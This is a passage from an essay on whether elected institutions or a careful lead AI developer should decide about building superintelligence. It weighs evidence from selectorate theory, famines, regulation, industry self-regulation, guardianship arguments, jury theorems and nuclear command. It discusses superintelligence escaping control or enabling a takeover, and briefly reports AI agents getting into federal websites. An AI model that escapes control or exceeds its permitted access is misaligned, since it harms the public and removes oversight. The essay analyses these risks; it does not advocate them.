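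Selectorate theory gives a less idealistic explanation of why elections help. The political scientists who developed it, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, assume that all leaders want to stay in office and ask whose support they need. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it that keeps the leader in power. This coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a dozen generals in a military junta.

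*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. A leader has 1,000 units of money to spend on public goods, such as clean water, which everybody enjoys, or on favours for her backers. Favours are worth their face value to whoever gets them. Public goods bring diminishing returns. If she spends *g* units on them, each person's benefit is the natural logarithm of *g*.

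One more unit of public goods is therefore worth 1/*g* to each backer. If she instead divides that unit among *W* backers as favours, each gets 1/*W*. So she buys public goods until *g* equals *W* and then switches to favours. With 10 backers she buys 10 units of public goods before switching, and with 500 she buys 500.

She doesn't have to spend the whole budget. A rival may offer to, but he cannot promise any particular person a place among his own backers, so joining him is a gamble. The leader pays her backers just enough to match that gamble and keeps the rest. If the selectorate has 900 people, the sums come out like this:

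| | Leader needs 10 backers | Leader needs 500 backers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on public goods | 10 | 500 |
| Spending on favours | 46 | 349 |
| Favours per backer | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| What the leader keeps | 944 | 151 |

The leader with 500 backers spends more on favours in total than the other leader, but each backer gets very little, and public goods are the cheaper way to keep that many people happy. Everyone outside the coalition therefore gets fifty times as much spending on public goods, even though she is no kinder than the other leader. By the same logic, a chief executive whose job depends on a dozen directors has little need to please the public, however much she may wish to.

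Later analysis weakened the evidence for the theory. In their 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors reported that coalition size predicted good government even after they allowed for other features of democracy. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a statistical mistake. The book controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not explain, rather than for democracy itself, so everything the two had in common was attributed to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, most of the important findings disappeared. In one test, larger coalitions went with lower government spending, although the theory predicted higher spending.

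Bueno de Mesquita's group accepted the criticism of the method but maintained that coalition size predicts public goods, and *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) has since introduced a better measure of it. It isn't clear whether public goods depend on the number of backers a leader needs or on something else that comes with elections, such as a free press. Turnover seems to matter too. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide and the more of their rewards they hand out as private favours, though coalition size had a larger effect. A developer that reached superintelligence first might be in charge for a very long time.

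### Famine

The best-known evidence that democracies protect their citizens' general interests is about famine. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argued that famines are fairly cheap to prevent, because they usually threaten a small part of the population and a government can save most of those people by paying them to work so that they can buy food. In his view, a government that has to face voters and newspapers will spend the money to do this.

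Sen mainly compares India and China. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and independent India has had no famine on that scale. China's famine between 1958 and 1961 killed perhaps 30 million. The Chinese government continued its disastrous farm policies for three years, partly because local officials reported harvests that did not exist and no newspaper could contradict them. Sen argues that a free press informs the government as well as embarrassing it. The head of a company can be misled in the same way if staff are afraid to report bad news.

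Critics have offered several counterexamples. Bangladesh had an elected government during its 1974 famine, and so did Sudan in 1988, when around a quarter of a million people may have died in the south during the civil war. People also died of hunger in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, and both countries held competitive elections. The 1972–73 drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra may have caused more than 100,000 extra deaths, according to the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna, although Sen cites it as a success because the state employed millions of people on relief works.

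Sen's defenders reply that some of these governments were hardly functioning democracies and that some of the famines were small. They have a point about Sudan, but if a famine counts as evidence that a democracy wasn't functioning, Sen's claim becomes true by definition. The claim does hold up in a weaker form, since no established democracy has let its own voters starve on anything like the Chinese scale.

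Democracy in India prevented famines but allowed chronic hunger to continue. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that, because India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's, as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in China's famine. They died a few at a time from poor food and poor medical care, and their deaths seldom made the front page.

### Growth and health

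Whether democracy makes people richer is less certain than it looked a few years ago. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, during which there were 122 switches to democracy and 71 switches back. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because countries tend to democratise after a slump and would partly recover anyway. The paper used three methods to allow for this, one of which used waves of democratisation in a country's region to identify transitions that its own economy had not caused. All three gave similar results, with democratisation raising GDP per person by about 20 percent after 25 years.

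Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reran the first of those methods on the same data. The method accounts for democracy and each country's own recent past, and assumes that global forces such as new technology change every country's output by the same amount. They reproduced the original estimate of 21 percent, then dropped the assumption because some countries are better placed than others to use new technology. The estimated long-run effect of democracy fell to between 4 and 6 percent, and was either statistically insignificant or only just significant.

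*The Curse of Democracy* (2021) even found that democracy slowed growth between 2001 and 2019. A difference in democracy about as large as that between Mexico and Denmark reduced annual growth by roughly two percentage points. To test whether democracy caused the slower growth, Narita and Sudo used historical influences on today's governments, such as how many European settlers died in each colony. They admit that none of these is ideal, since a deadly climate may harm an economy directly. Still, five versions of the method gave similar results, and controlling for how rich each country already was made little difference. Taken together, these studies make growth a weak argument either for or against democracy.

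The evidence on health is better. In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) studied 170 countries. They compared each of 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 with a weighted average of autocracies that had resembled it in income, schooling, urbanisation and child mortality. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, excluding HIV, was 3 percent higher in the new democracies. A 15-year-old who could otherwise expect to live another 55 years would gain a little over a year and a half.

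Bollyky and colleagues' results also fit the idea that elections account for the link between democracy and lower death rates. When they removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, its link with deaths from heart disease, tuberculosis and road injuries was no longer statistically significant. Removing free speech or any other component did not have this effect. Democracy also explained 22 percent of the change in heart disease deaths within countries, while GDP explained 12 percent.

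The study found no clear effect of democracy on deaths from HIV, diabetes or childbirth, and autocracies such as Ethiopia and Rwanda have greatly extended life expectancy with the help of foreign aid. The study is also observational, and the gain appeared within a year of the change of government, faster than new clinics could have produced it. Part of the gain may therefore come from other things that were improving at the time.

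### Whose interests?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined whether an elected government serves the general interest or only the interests of people with money. It covered 1,779 changes to US policy proposed between 1981 and 2002, and compared support among middle-income and high-income people, along with the positions of the main interest groups, with whether each change became policy within four years. Changes supported by one in five affluent people were adopted about 18 percent of the time, and those supported by four in five were adopted 45 percent of the time. After accounting for the affluent and the interest groups, the study found that the average citizen's opinion had close to zero influence.

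Several researchers have disputed that last result. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that rich and average Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion moved the government. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined the same proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of them. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53 percent of the time. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

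Gilens has defended his findings. In *Simulating representation* he recalculated the margins of error by another method, got almost the same answer, and said the estimates were easily precise enough to tell a tiny influence from a large one. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) he repeats that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but says this is because they happen to want the same things as richer people.

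Researchers were still debating this in 2026. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns criticises this research for combining proposals that the affluent favour more than poorer people do with proposals that they favour less. Combining them can hide a pattern that exists within each set, an effect called Simpson's paradox. But he concedes that a proposal is more likely to become law when the affluent favour it more than poorer people do. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated ...”* (2026), an exchange about the paper, he adds that "the affluent" here means roughly the top fifth of earners, not the truly rich.

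How much this matters depends on the danger. Rich and poor have the same interest in not dying, so relying on their interests to coincide would protect ordinary people quite well against technical risk, but badly against political risk, where those interests diverge. Gilens and Page also cite an older theory that business groups win most easily when few people are watching, and most voters pay little attention to AI companies' lobbying over technical rules. Still, an American who has almost no influence on Congress has even less on the board of an AI company, since she can at least vote against her representative.

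### Disasters that have not happened yet

Voters can punish a government for a famine more easily than they can reward one for preventing flood damage. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American counties that received more disaster relief gave more votes to the president's party at the next election, but counties that received more money for preparedness did not. Yet they estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent about 3 billion dollars a year on relief and less than 200 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

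This is a serious problem for Hibbard's side, and it comes from the voters themselves. Preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence is preparedness in its purest form, since if it works nothing happens. Selectorate theory doesn't help either. A leader who needs millions of votes will buy the public goods that voters notice. (Nuclear weapons are a stranger case, because voters have hardly any say in their use.)

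Narita and Sudo found that more democratic countries had more Covid-19 deaths in 2020, about 350 more per million people for the same Mexico-to-Denmark difference. They attribute this to weaker and narrower measures at the start of the pandemic, not to slower ones. They acknowledge that dishonest death counts in autocracies could explain some of the gap. The data also end before vaccines arrived and before China abruptly dropped its restrictions in December 2022, after which probably more than a million people died. Democracies' record looks less bad over the whole pandemic than in its first year.

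There is no comparable study of whether private companies prepare better for rare catastrophes. A firm can plan further ahead than the next election, but its shareholders, who see the cost of preparation every quarter, can be short-sighted just as voters can. A firm can also go bankrupt, which limits how much of the damage from a very large disaster it would pay for.

### When regulators succeeded and when they failed

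Regulation is closer to what Hibbard had in mind than elections and floods are. One of its most famous successes began in September 1960, when the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been buying without a prescription since 1957. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, thought the safety data were poor. The law then let a drug go on sale if the agency did not object within 60 days, so she kept objecting and asking for more evidence. By the time West Germany withdrew the drug in November 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world. About 17 of them were American, and some of their mothers had taken samples that the company gave to doctors.

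West Germany and Britain were democracies too, and both let thalidomide through, so democracy alone does not explain why Americans were protected. In the United States, the company had to satisfy an official before it could sell the drug, and the official could refuse because the evidence was thin, without having to prove harm. This rule protected Americans even though Kelsey did not know that thalidomide deformed babies.

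The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and had not told pilots about it. In October 2018 the software helped cause the crash of a Lion Air flight, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, two days before the United States did.

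The Boeing 737 MAX is often cited as a failure of government, and the FAA did fail, by leaving Boeing to check its own work. That makes the case a poor argument for letting AI developers check theirs. Aviation as a whole has also become much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a co-author calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings around 1970 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Manufacturers and airlines deserve some of the credit, because passengers don't want to fly with a company whose planes crash.

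Democracies have done much worse with harms that nobody can see happening. In 1924, workers in New Jersey died while making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive. The US Surgeon General called a conference, a committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. For the next forty years, a scientist paid by the industry did most of the research on the additive's safety. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and banned it for cars in 1996. General Motors and Standard Oil, which had created the business, did not stop it sooner. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or nearly three each.

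Most of the harm from climate change falls on people who are abroad or not yet born, and Mill's argument does not extend to them. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that warming had begun, and governments signed a treaty in 1992. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Some elected governments have still achieved a lot. Britain has roughly halved its emissions over the same period, while China's have more than tripled. But no country's voters have shown that they will willingly pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

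The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, before researchers had established what caused the hole. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its members could tighten the limits as the evidence improved. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

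With the Montreal Protocol, governments acted together on a forecast. Their problem was unusually easy because a small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases, substitutes were within reach, and ordinary people barely noticed the change. Only a small number of companies are near the front in AI too, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would be as profitable. Democracies also can't be given all the credit for the treaty, because the Soviet Union signed it as well.

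### What happens when companies regulate themselves

Almost all the statistical evidence so far compares democracies with autocracies. Someone who favors trusting the lead developer could accept all of it, because they aren't proposing to give AI to an autocracy. The relevant comparison is between elected regulators and well-intentioned private companies, and the closest evidence comes from industries that have promised to regulate themselves.

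The chemical industry made such a promise after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Under a programme called Responsible Care, American members of the industry's trade association adopted codes on pollution, safety and openness. For years the association did not send in outside inspectors or penalise members who ignored the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' plants with those of other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without following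 its codes.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported in 2013 that plants in Responsible Care polluted about 16 percent more than similar plants outside it. In a separate study, however, they found that membership cut the likelihood of industrial accidents by more than two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the pollution leaves the site.

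This gives the lead developer's supporters a real argument. A superintelligence that escaped control would kill its builders along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to prevent the accident. But they would also get a very large share of the rewards if it worked, and they make up a tiny share of those who would die if it didn't. They could therefore accept a gamble that is terrible for everybody else. The accident findings are not reassuring about political risk, because a company that came to dominate everyone else would not be one of the victims.

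Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record seldom improved.

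Goodwill helped, since the volunteers did better than those who signed up under threat. But it worked best with an inspector nearby, so self-regulation looks like a useful addition to government regulation but a poor replacement for it. The White House accord, which has no public authority behind it, is closer to the early Responsible Care program.

But Yudkowsky wanted people to trust the ablest careful project, not a whole industry, and averages over thousands of factories can hide a few very good companies. Volvo, a fair example, introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. Yet in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a belt, and use rose steeply after states made it compulsory. Volvo's good intentions led to the invention, but the company had no power to make careless people use it. A careful AI developer would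 have the same difficulty with careless competitors unless it was willing to take the power to compel them.

### Learning only after the disaster

Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because of a law that Congress passed in 1938. The year before, a company had sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 Americans died. The birth defects caused by thalidomide prompted Congress to pass a stronger law in 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug works before they sell it. The Bhopal disaster led to the American law that makes factories publish their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox used the data published under that law. Congress tightened aircraft certification in 2020, after 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

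Democracies usually learn from disasters. A product kills some people, newspapers report it, voters get angry, and the survivors write a better rule. This only works if the survivors still have the power to write rules. There might be no survivors if a superintelligence escaped control, and if a few people used one to take over, legislatures might still hold hearings but have no power to act on them.

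Smaller AI accidents could come first and prompt regulation, but they would have to frighten people enough without killing everyone. Even after OpenAI's agents got into federal websites, the US government settled for the White House accord.

Private developers have the same weakness. Boeing had been building aircraft for a century, yet it fixed its software only after two crashes. A company that builds a superintelligence with no outside check would have to foresee the fatal mistake, and none of the companies in these cases managed anything that hard. A regulator would need less foresight if the law made the developer prove its system safe beforehand, as the 1938 law did for drugs. But legislators would have to pass that law before a superintelligence had killed anybody. Among these cases, only the ozone treaty comes close to a precedent, and governments agreed to it after scientists had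 found the hole over Antarctica.

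## Should the people who know most decide for everyone?

Preventing a disaster that has never happened takes foresight, and a few specialists may have much more of it than voters or legislators. This is an old argument against democracy. Trusting a well-intentioned lead developer with superintelligence is a form of what political theorists call guardianship, which is rule by a minority supposedly better qualified than the public to judge the common good.

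Switching on a superintelligence would affect everybody, and nobody could reverse the decision if no court or army could stop the system. A developer therefore can't settle the matter by saying that it only wants to build something, not to rule anyone, though that would be a fair reply from a company that sells chatbots. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture taken from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) distinguished delegating authority from signing it away. Voters delegate power to a president and can take it back at the next election, whereas under guardianship they could take it back only by revolution. Today's developers are not guardians yet, because they still have to obey the law. One of them would become a guardian if it built a superintelligence that obeyed it and that no government could overrule.

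### Plato's argument and Dahl's replies

Plato gave the classic argument for rule by those who know most in the *Republic*, around 375 BC. He compared a city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm. None of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one man who has studied it as a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, after an education that lasted until they were fifty. Dahl found the same idea in Confucius and in Lenin's claim that his party had special knowledge of the laws of history. Dahl did not think that its abuse by brutal regimes refuted it, since democratic ideas have been abused too.

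Put as premises, the argument is short:

1. Some decisions take rare knowledge, both of what will happen and of what is right.
2. A few people have that knowledge, and most people do not.
3. Those few will use it for the common good.

Therefore those few should decide.

Dahl thought nuclear weapons policy was probably the strongest case for guardianship, because few policies are as complicated and none could harm as many people. Superintelligence is at least as strong a case, because hardly anyone can follow the research and a mistake could kill everyone.

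Dahl agreed that the technical knowledge was rare but denied it was enough. Nuclear policy also raises moral questions, such as whether a country may threaten another's cities, whether it should retaliate after its own are destroyed, and whether surrender is ever better than fighting on. The people who made American nuclear policy had no special ability to answer these questions, and he suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

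The same goes for how much risk to accept. Dahl imagined two strategies for dealing with nuclear war. The first has a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills almost every American. The second has a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but the war would kill about a quarter of them. No expert can say which is right. A choice about superintelligence could look similar. Suppose a company could build it in five years with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, or in thirty years with a 0.5 percent chance, and that it would cure most diseases once built. Researchers might be able to estimate the percentages, but they could not work out from those estimates whether to wait. A dying man and the parent of a newborn might reasonably disagree.

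Training does not even make people consistent about risk. Dahl cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the same options are described by the number who will die, most people switch to the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. This removes one reason for preferring experts, though it doesn't favour voters, who make the same mistake.

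Experts also go wrong when a problem extends beyond their field. The United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics relying on common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to one warhead per missile. In 1982 the American air defence command's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power. The official in charge of the "Football", the locked briefcase that a president needs to order a nuclear launch, wrote that no president from Johnson to Carter could have opened it.

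Dahl picked these examples to suit his case, and voters probably wouldn't have thought to check the generator either. His examples are a reason to let outsiders question the experts, but not to replace the experts.

Dahl's remaining doubt was about motives. Plato's guardians could own almost no private property, so that they would not rule for their own benefit. No leading AI company restricts its leaders' property in this way. Dahl shared Lord Acton's view that power tends to corrupt and, like Sen, thought that powerful rulers get distorted information. He gave the lecture in Chile, under General Pinochet's dictatorship, and pointed out that authoritarian regimes around the world claimed to be the true guardians of the common good.

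He also observed that nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose guardians, train them, or remove the ones who turn out badly. This may be the biggest problem with trusting the lead developer. It gets the job by being ahead, which takes talent, money and speed, and nobody picks it for its wisdom or character.

A superintelligence that cared about everyone might escape most of these objections. It could master every field at once, which no human expert can, and it might not be corruptible. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this in 2001. But the public would have only the programmers' word that they had built one, so people would still have to decide whether to trust the programmers.

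### Being right and being in charge

*Estlund on Epistocracy* recounts that many democrats reply to guardianship by denying that political questions have right answers, or that only a few people know them. ("Epistocracy" means rule by those who know.) The American philosopher David Estlund finds neither reply conclusive, but he thinks the argument for guardianship fails even if the experts do know best. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than her patient does, but she is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has agreed to it.

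Estlund's *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) argues that power over others can be justified, but only on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. Objections from the crazy and the vicious don't count. A majority needs such a justification too, because it also has power over people. Even if the pope knows God's will, it would be wrong to force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because a reasonable atheist can doubt that he knows it. A developer that had solved alignment would be in the same position, since most people would have no way to tell that it had.

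Estlund thinks democracy can pass this test because it doesn't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's. He also thinks democracy has to be better than chance at finding good laws. A coin flip would be just as fair as an election, yet nobody would feel bound by laws chosen that way. He compares elections to jury trials. A jailer who is sure the jury was wrong still may not free the prisoner, because a proper trial is a decent way of finding the truth even though it sometimes fails.

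Some reasonable people reject democracy too, so a strict version of the test might rule out every government. The test works better as a comparison. Someone who thinks little of voters can still see why each person should get one vote, but only people who already believe a group knows best will accept that as a reason to let it decide for everyone.

The people who know most could decide for everyone if the public consented, but it has not. John Locke argued that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that nobody can consent to something without realising it. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to let its maker decide the future of humanity. Polls do not show consent either. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. *Americans want regulation or prohibition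 of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) applies Estlund's question to voters, asking what gives an ignorant fellow citizen any share of power over him. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, one that follows a conspiracy theory, and one that convicts a man for being Muslim. He argues that none of these verdicts would bind the defendant. Elections also impose serious decisions by force, so Brennan thinks people have a right to competent voters, and he suggests requiring citizens to pass an exam before they vote. A Cato Institute review of his later book *Against Democracy* describes two more options, extra votes for people who pass and a council of the knowledgeable that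 could veto any democratic decision.

Brennan says he avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he does not claim that experts should rule, only that incompetent people should not. He admits that reasonable people could object to any voter exam. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates but follows her well-informed sister's advice may vote sensibly and still fail. Estlund worries in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that educated people may share some trait, which nobody has thought to check for, that distorts their moral judgement enough to outweigh what they know. The same could be true of AI researchers, who are mostly well paid and tend to believe in what they are building. Brennan accepts that restricted voting might be unjust, but thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

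Brennan's principle that people may not impose a momentous decision on others unless they are competent to make it applies to developers as well as voters. No developer has solved alignment, so by that standard today's companies are no more fit to gamble with everyone's lives than uninformed voters are. This is a reason for nobody to build superintelligence yet, and voters can support a rule against building it for now without understanding how the technology works.

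### Can a crowd judge what its members barely understand?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a crowd can be a better judge than any of its members. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2 percent of the time. So the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

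Bigger groups do better still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, the majority among 17 such voters is right about 80 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 51 percent of the time, a group needs 1,771 voters to reach 80 percent and 9,999 to reach about 97.7 percent.

The theorem also works in reverse, so a large electorate whose members do slightly worse than a coin toss is almost certain to be wrong. If three voters are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time. With 9,999 voters who are each right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2.3 percent of the time.

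Estlund points out that people can easily do worse than a coin flip, because their beliefs form a system and that system may be bad. Their judgments also aren't independent, and *Jury Theorems* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, explains that a secret ballot is not enough to make them so. If ten thousand people rely on the same misleading article, they will tend to make the same mistake, and together they may know little more than one of them does. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the idea that a huge electorate is nearly infallible, though they think it can still be more reliable than a small one.

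Shared evidence is a problem inside AI companies too. If a thousand researchers use the same tests, read the same internal memos and own shares in the same company, their agreement that a model is safe does not amount to a thousand independent opinions.

Whether the public is more like the 60 percent voters or the 40 percent voters depends on the question. It may well be more like the 40 percent voters on the speed of takeoff. A fuller analysis of the same survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that few Americans expect expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. If they are wrong, they share the same error, so polling more of them would not help. Most people have no basis for an opinion on how to align a superintelligence.

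The public clearly opposes going ahead before anyone can show that the system is safe. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Gallup found that 80 percent of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent would put speed first. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation and acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question. But its findings are consistent with Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), in which 63 percent said "too quickly" and 2 percent said "too slowly".

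We can't use Condorcet's theorem to judge whether those majorities are right, because it applies only where one answer is correct regardless of what the voters want. How much danger to accept for faster progress depends partly on what people want. So even if the public understands the technology poorly, it may still be the best authority on which risks it is willing to take.

Some participants in the 2003 debate thought this greatly overestimated the public. One, who signed as Samantha, wrote in a message on Hibbard's website that most Americans could not find Iraq on a map. Estlund observes that parents also do badly in quizzes about raising children, which doesn't prove that they raise them badly.

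Yudkowsky's subtler complaint was that Congress could not understand how little it knew. In the same message, which Hibbard also keeps, he added that being elected makes this worse, because people who feel they have the voters behind them lack humility in the face of nature. This is a real danger, because legislators who don't know they are ignorant may pass a law without asking for advice.

The complaint is strongest against laws that tell engineers how to design an AI, and weaker against laws that make a company prove its product is safe, like the one Frances Kelsey used against thalidomide. Such laws still require officials who can read the evidence, and governments may struggle to hire enough of them. But specialists misjudge the limits of their knowledge too. Dahl quotes the mathematician John Kemeny, who led the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny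 described scientists whose beliefs bordered on fanaticism and who confidently stated things they knew were improbable.

### Nuclear weapons, the exception democracies made

Democracies already leave one decision about everybody's survival, whether to use nuclear weapons, to a few people. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), Dahl wrote that secrecy had given a handful of people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than those of any old-fashioned dictator. He also suspected that atomic energy was one of a growing number of problems unsuited to democratic processes. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Sterre van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* recounts Richard Nixon's boast in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would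 be dead.

Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), asks how much of this was unavoidable. The usual justification is that missiles arrive within minutes, which leaves no time to consult anyone. Van Buuren replies that this applies only to retaliation, and only if a country insists on retaliating at once. A first strike allows more time. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on one after a Soviet attack on Europe, long enough to consult at least some legislators. India has chosen delayed retaliation, and submarines that survive an attack could fire weeks later.

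Part of the hurry to decide on nuclear retaliation comes from a wish to keep the decision democratic. If an elected leader has to authorise retaliation, she must do it before the bombs kill her, which leaves no time to ask anyone else. The alternatives are to let other people give the order or to leave secret instructions, as British prime ministers do in sealed letters carried on nuclear submarines.

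Van Buuren thinks much of the secrecy was a choice too. Some of it protects weapon designs, but some hides whether a leader would actually use the weapons. A candidate who would never use nuclear weapons has to sound exactly like one who would, so voters cannot tell which one they are electing. A government could be far more open if it believed its weapons deterred enemies simply by existing. Instead, American nuclear documents stay secret for an average of 57 years, and governments have used secrecy to hide costs and accidents from voters.

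Other limits would remain under any strategy. A nuclear war would move too fast for the public to stop, and it could destroy the courts and elections that would hold anyone responsible. It would also harm people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in a nuclear-armed country. Even if every American and Russian could vote on a nuclear war, about 94 percent of humanity would have no say. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that governments could make control of them much more democratic.

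Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which a supporter of guardianship could cite as evidence that the arrangement has worked. Van Buuren attributes this partly to luck. We can also learn little from this record about whether secrecy was necessary, because no nuclear power has tried openness. Secrecy did cause harm by helping France carry out tests in Polynesia that exposed thousands of civilians to radiation.

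The nuclear record therefore counts mainly against exempting a technology from democratic control. It also counts somewhat against democracy, because elected governments made the exemption and voters have tolerated it for eighty years. A legislature that gave up control of nuclear weapons might also give up control of superintelligence if convinced that there was no time to debate.

Superintelligence could also act too fast to stop and would affect people in every country. But switching it on is more like launching a first strike than retaliating. The developer is not under attack, so there is time to ask other people, unless the developer believes that a rival is about to switch on something worse.

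### A proof that nobody else can check

If a company has a correct proof that its superintelligent AI is safe, but only its forty best researchers can follow the proof, may the company switch the AI on?

The argument for going ahead is that the AI is safe and that more people will die if it is delayed. More than 150,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that the AI might cure. The public's doubts are reasonable but, in this case, mistaken.

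However, the company can act only on its belief that its proof is correct, and a company with a subtle error in its proof would believe the same thing. Any rule that lets the first company go ahead also lets the second. Suppose, for illustration, that one such proof in ten has a fatal error. If ten companies each relied on their own proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one fatal error would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the first AI prevented all the others, as Yudkowsky expected, the chance would be 10 percent, which is still far more risk than people accept when they board an aircraft.

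The proof may also leave out something people care about. It could show that the AI will never escape control or kill anyone by accident, but not whom the AI will obey.

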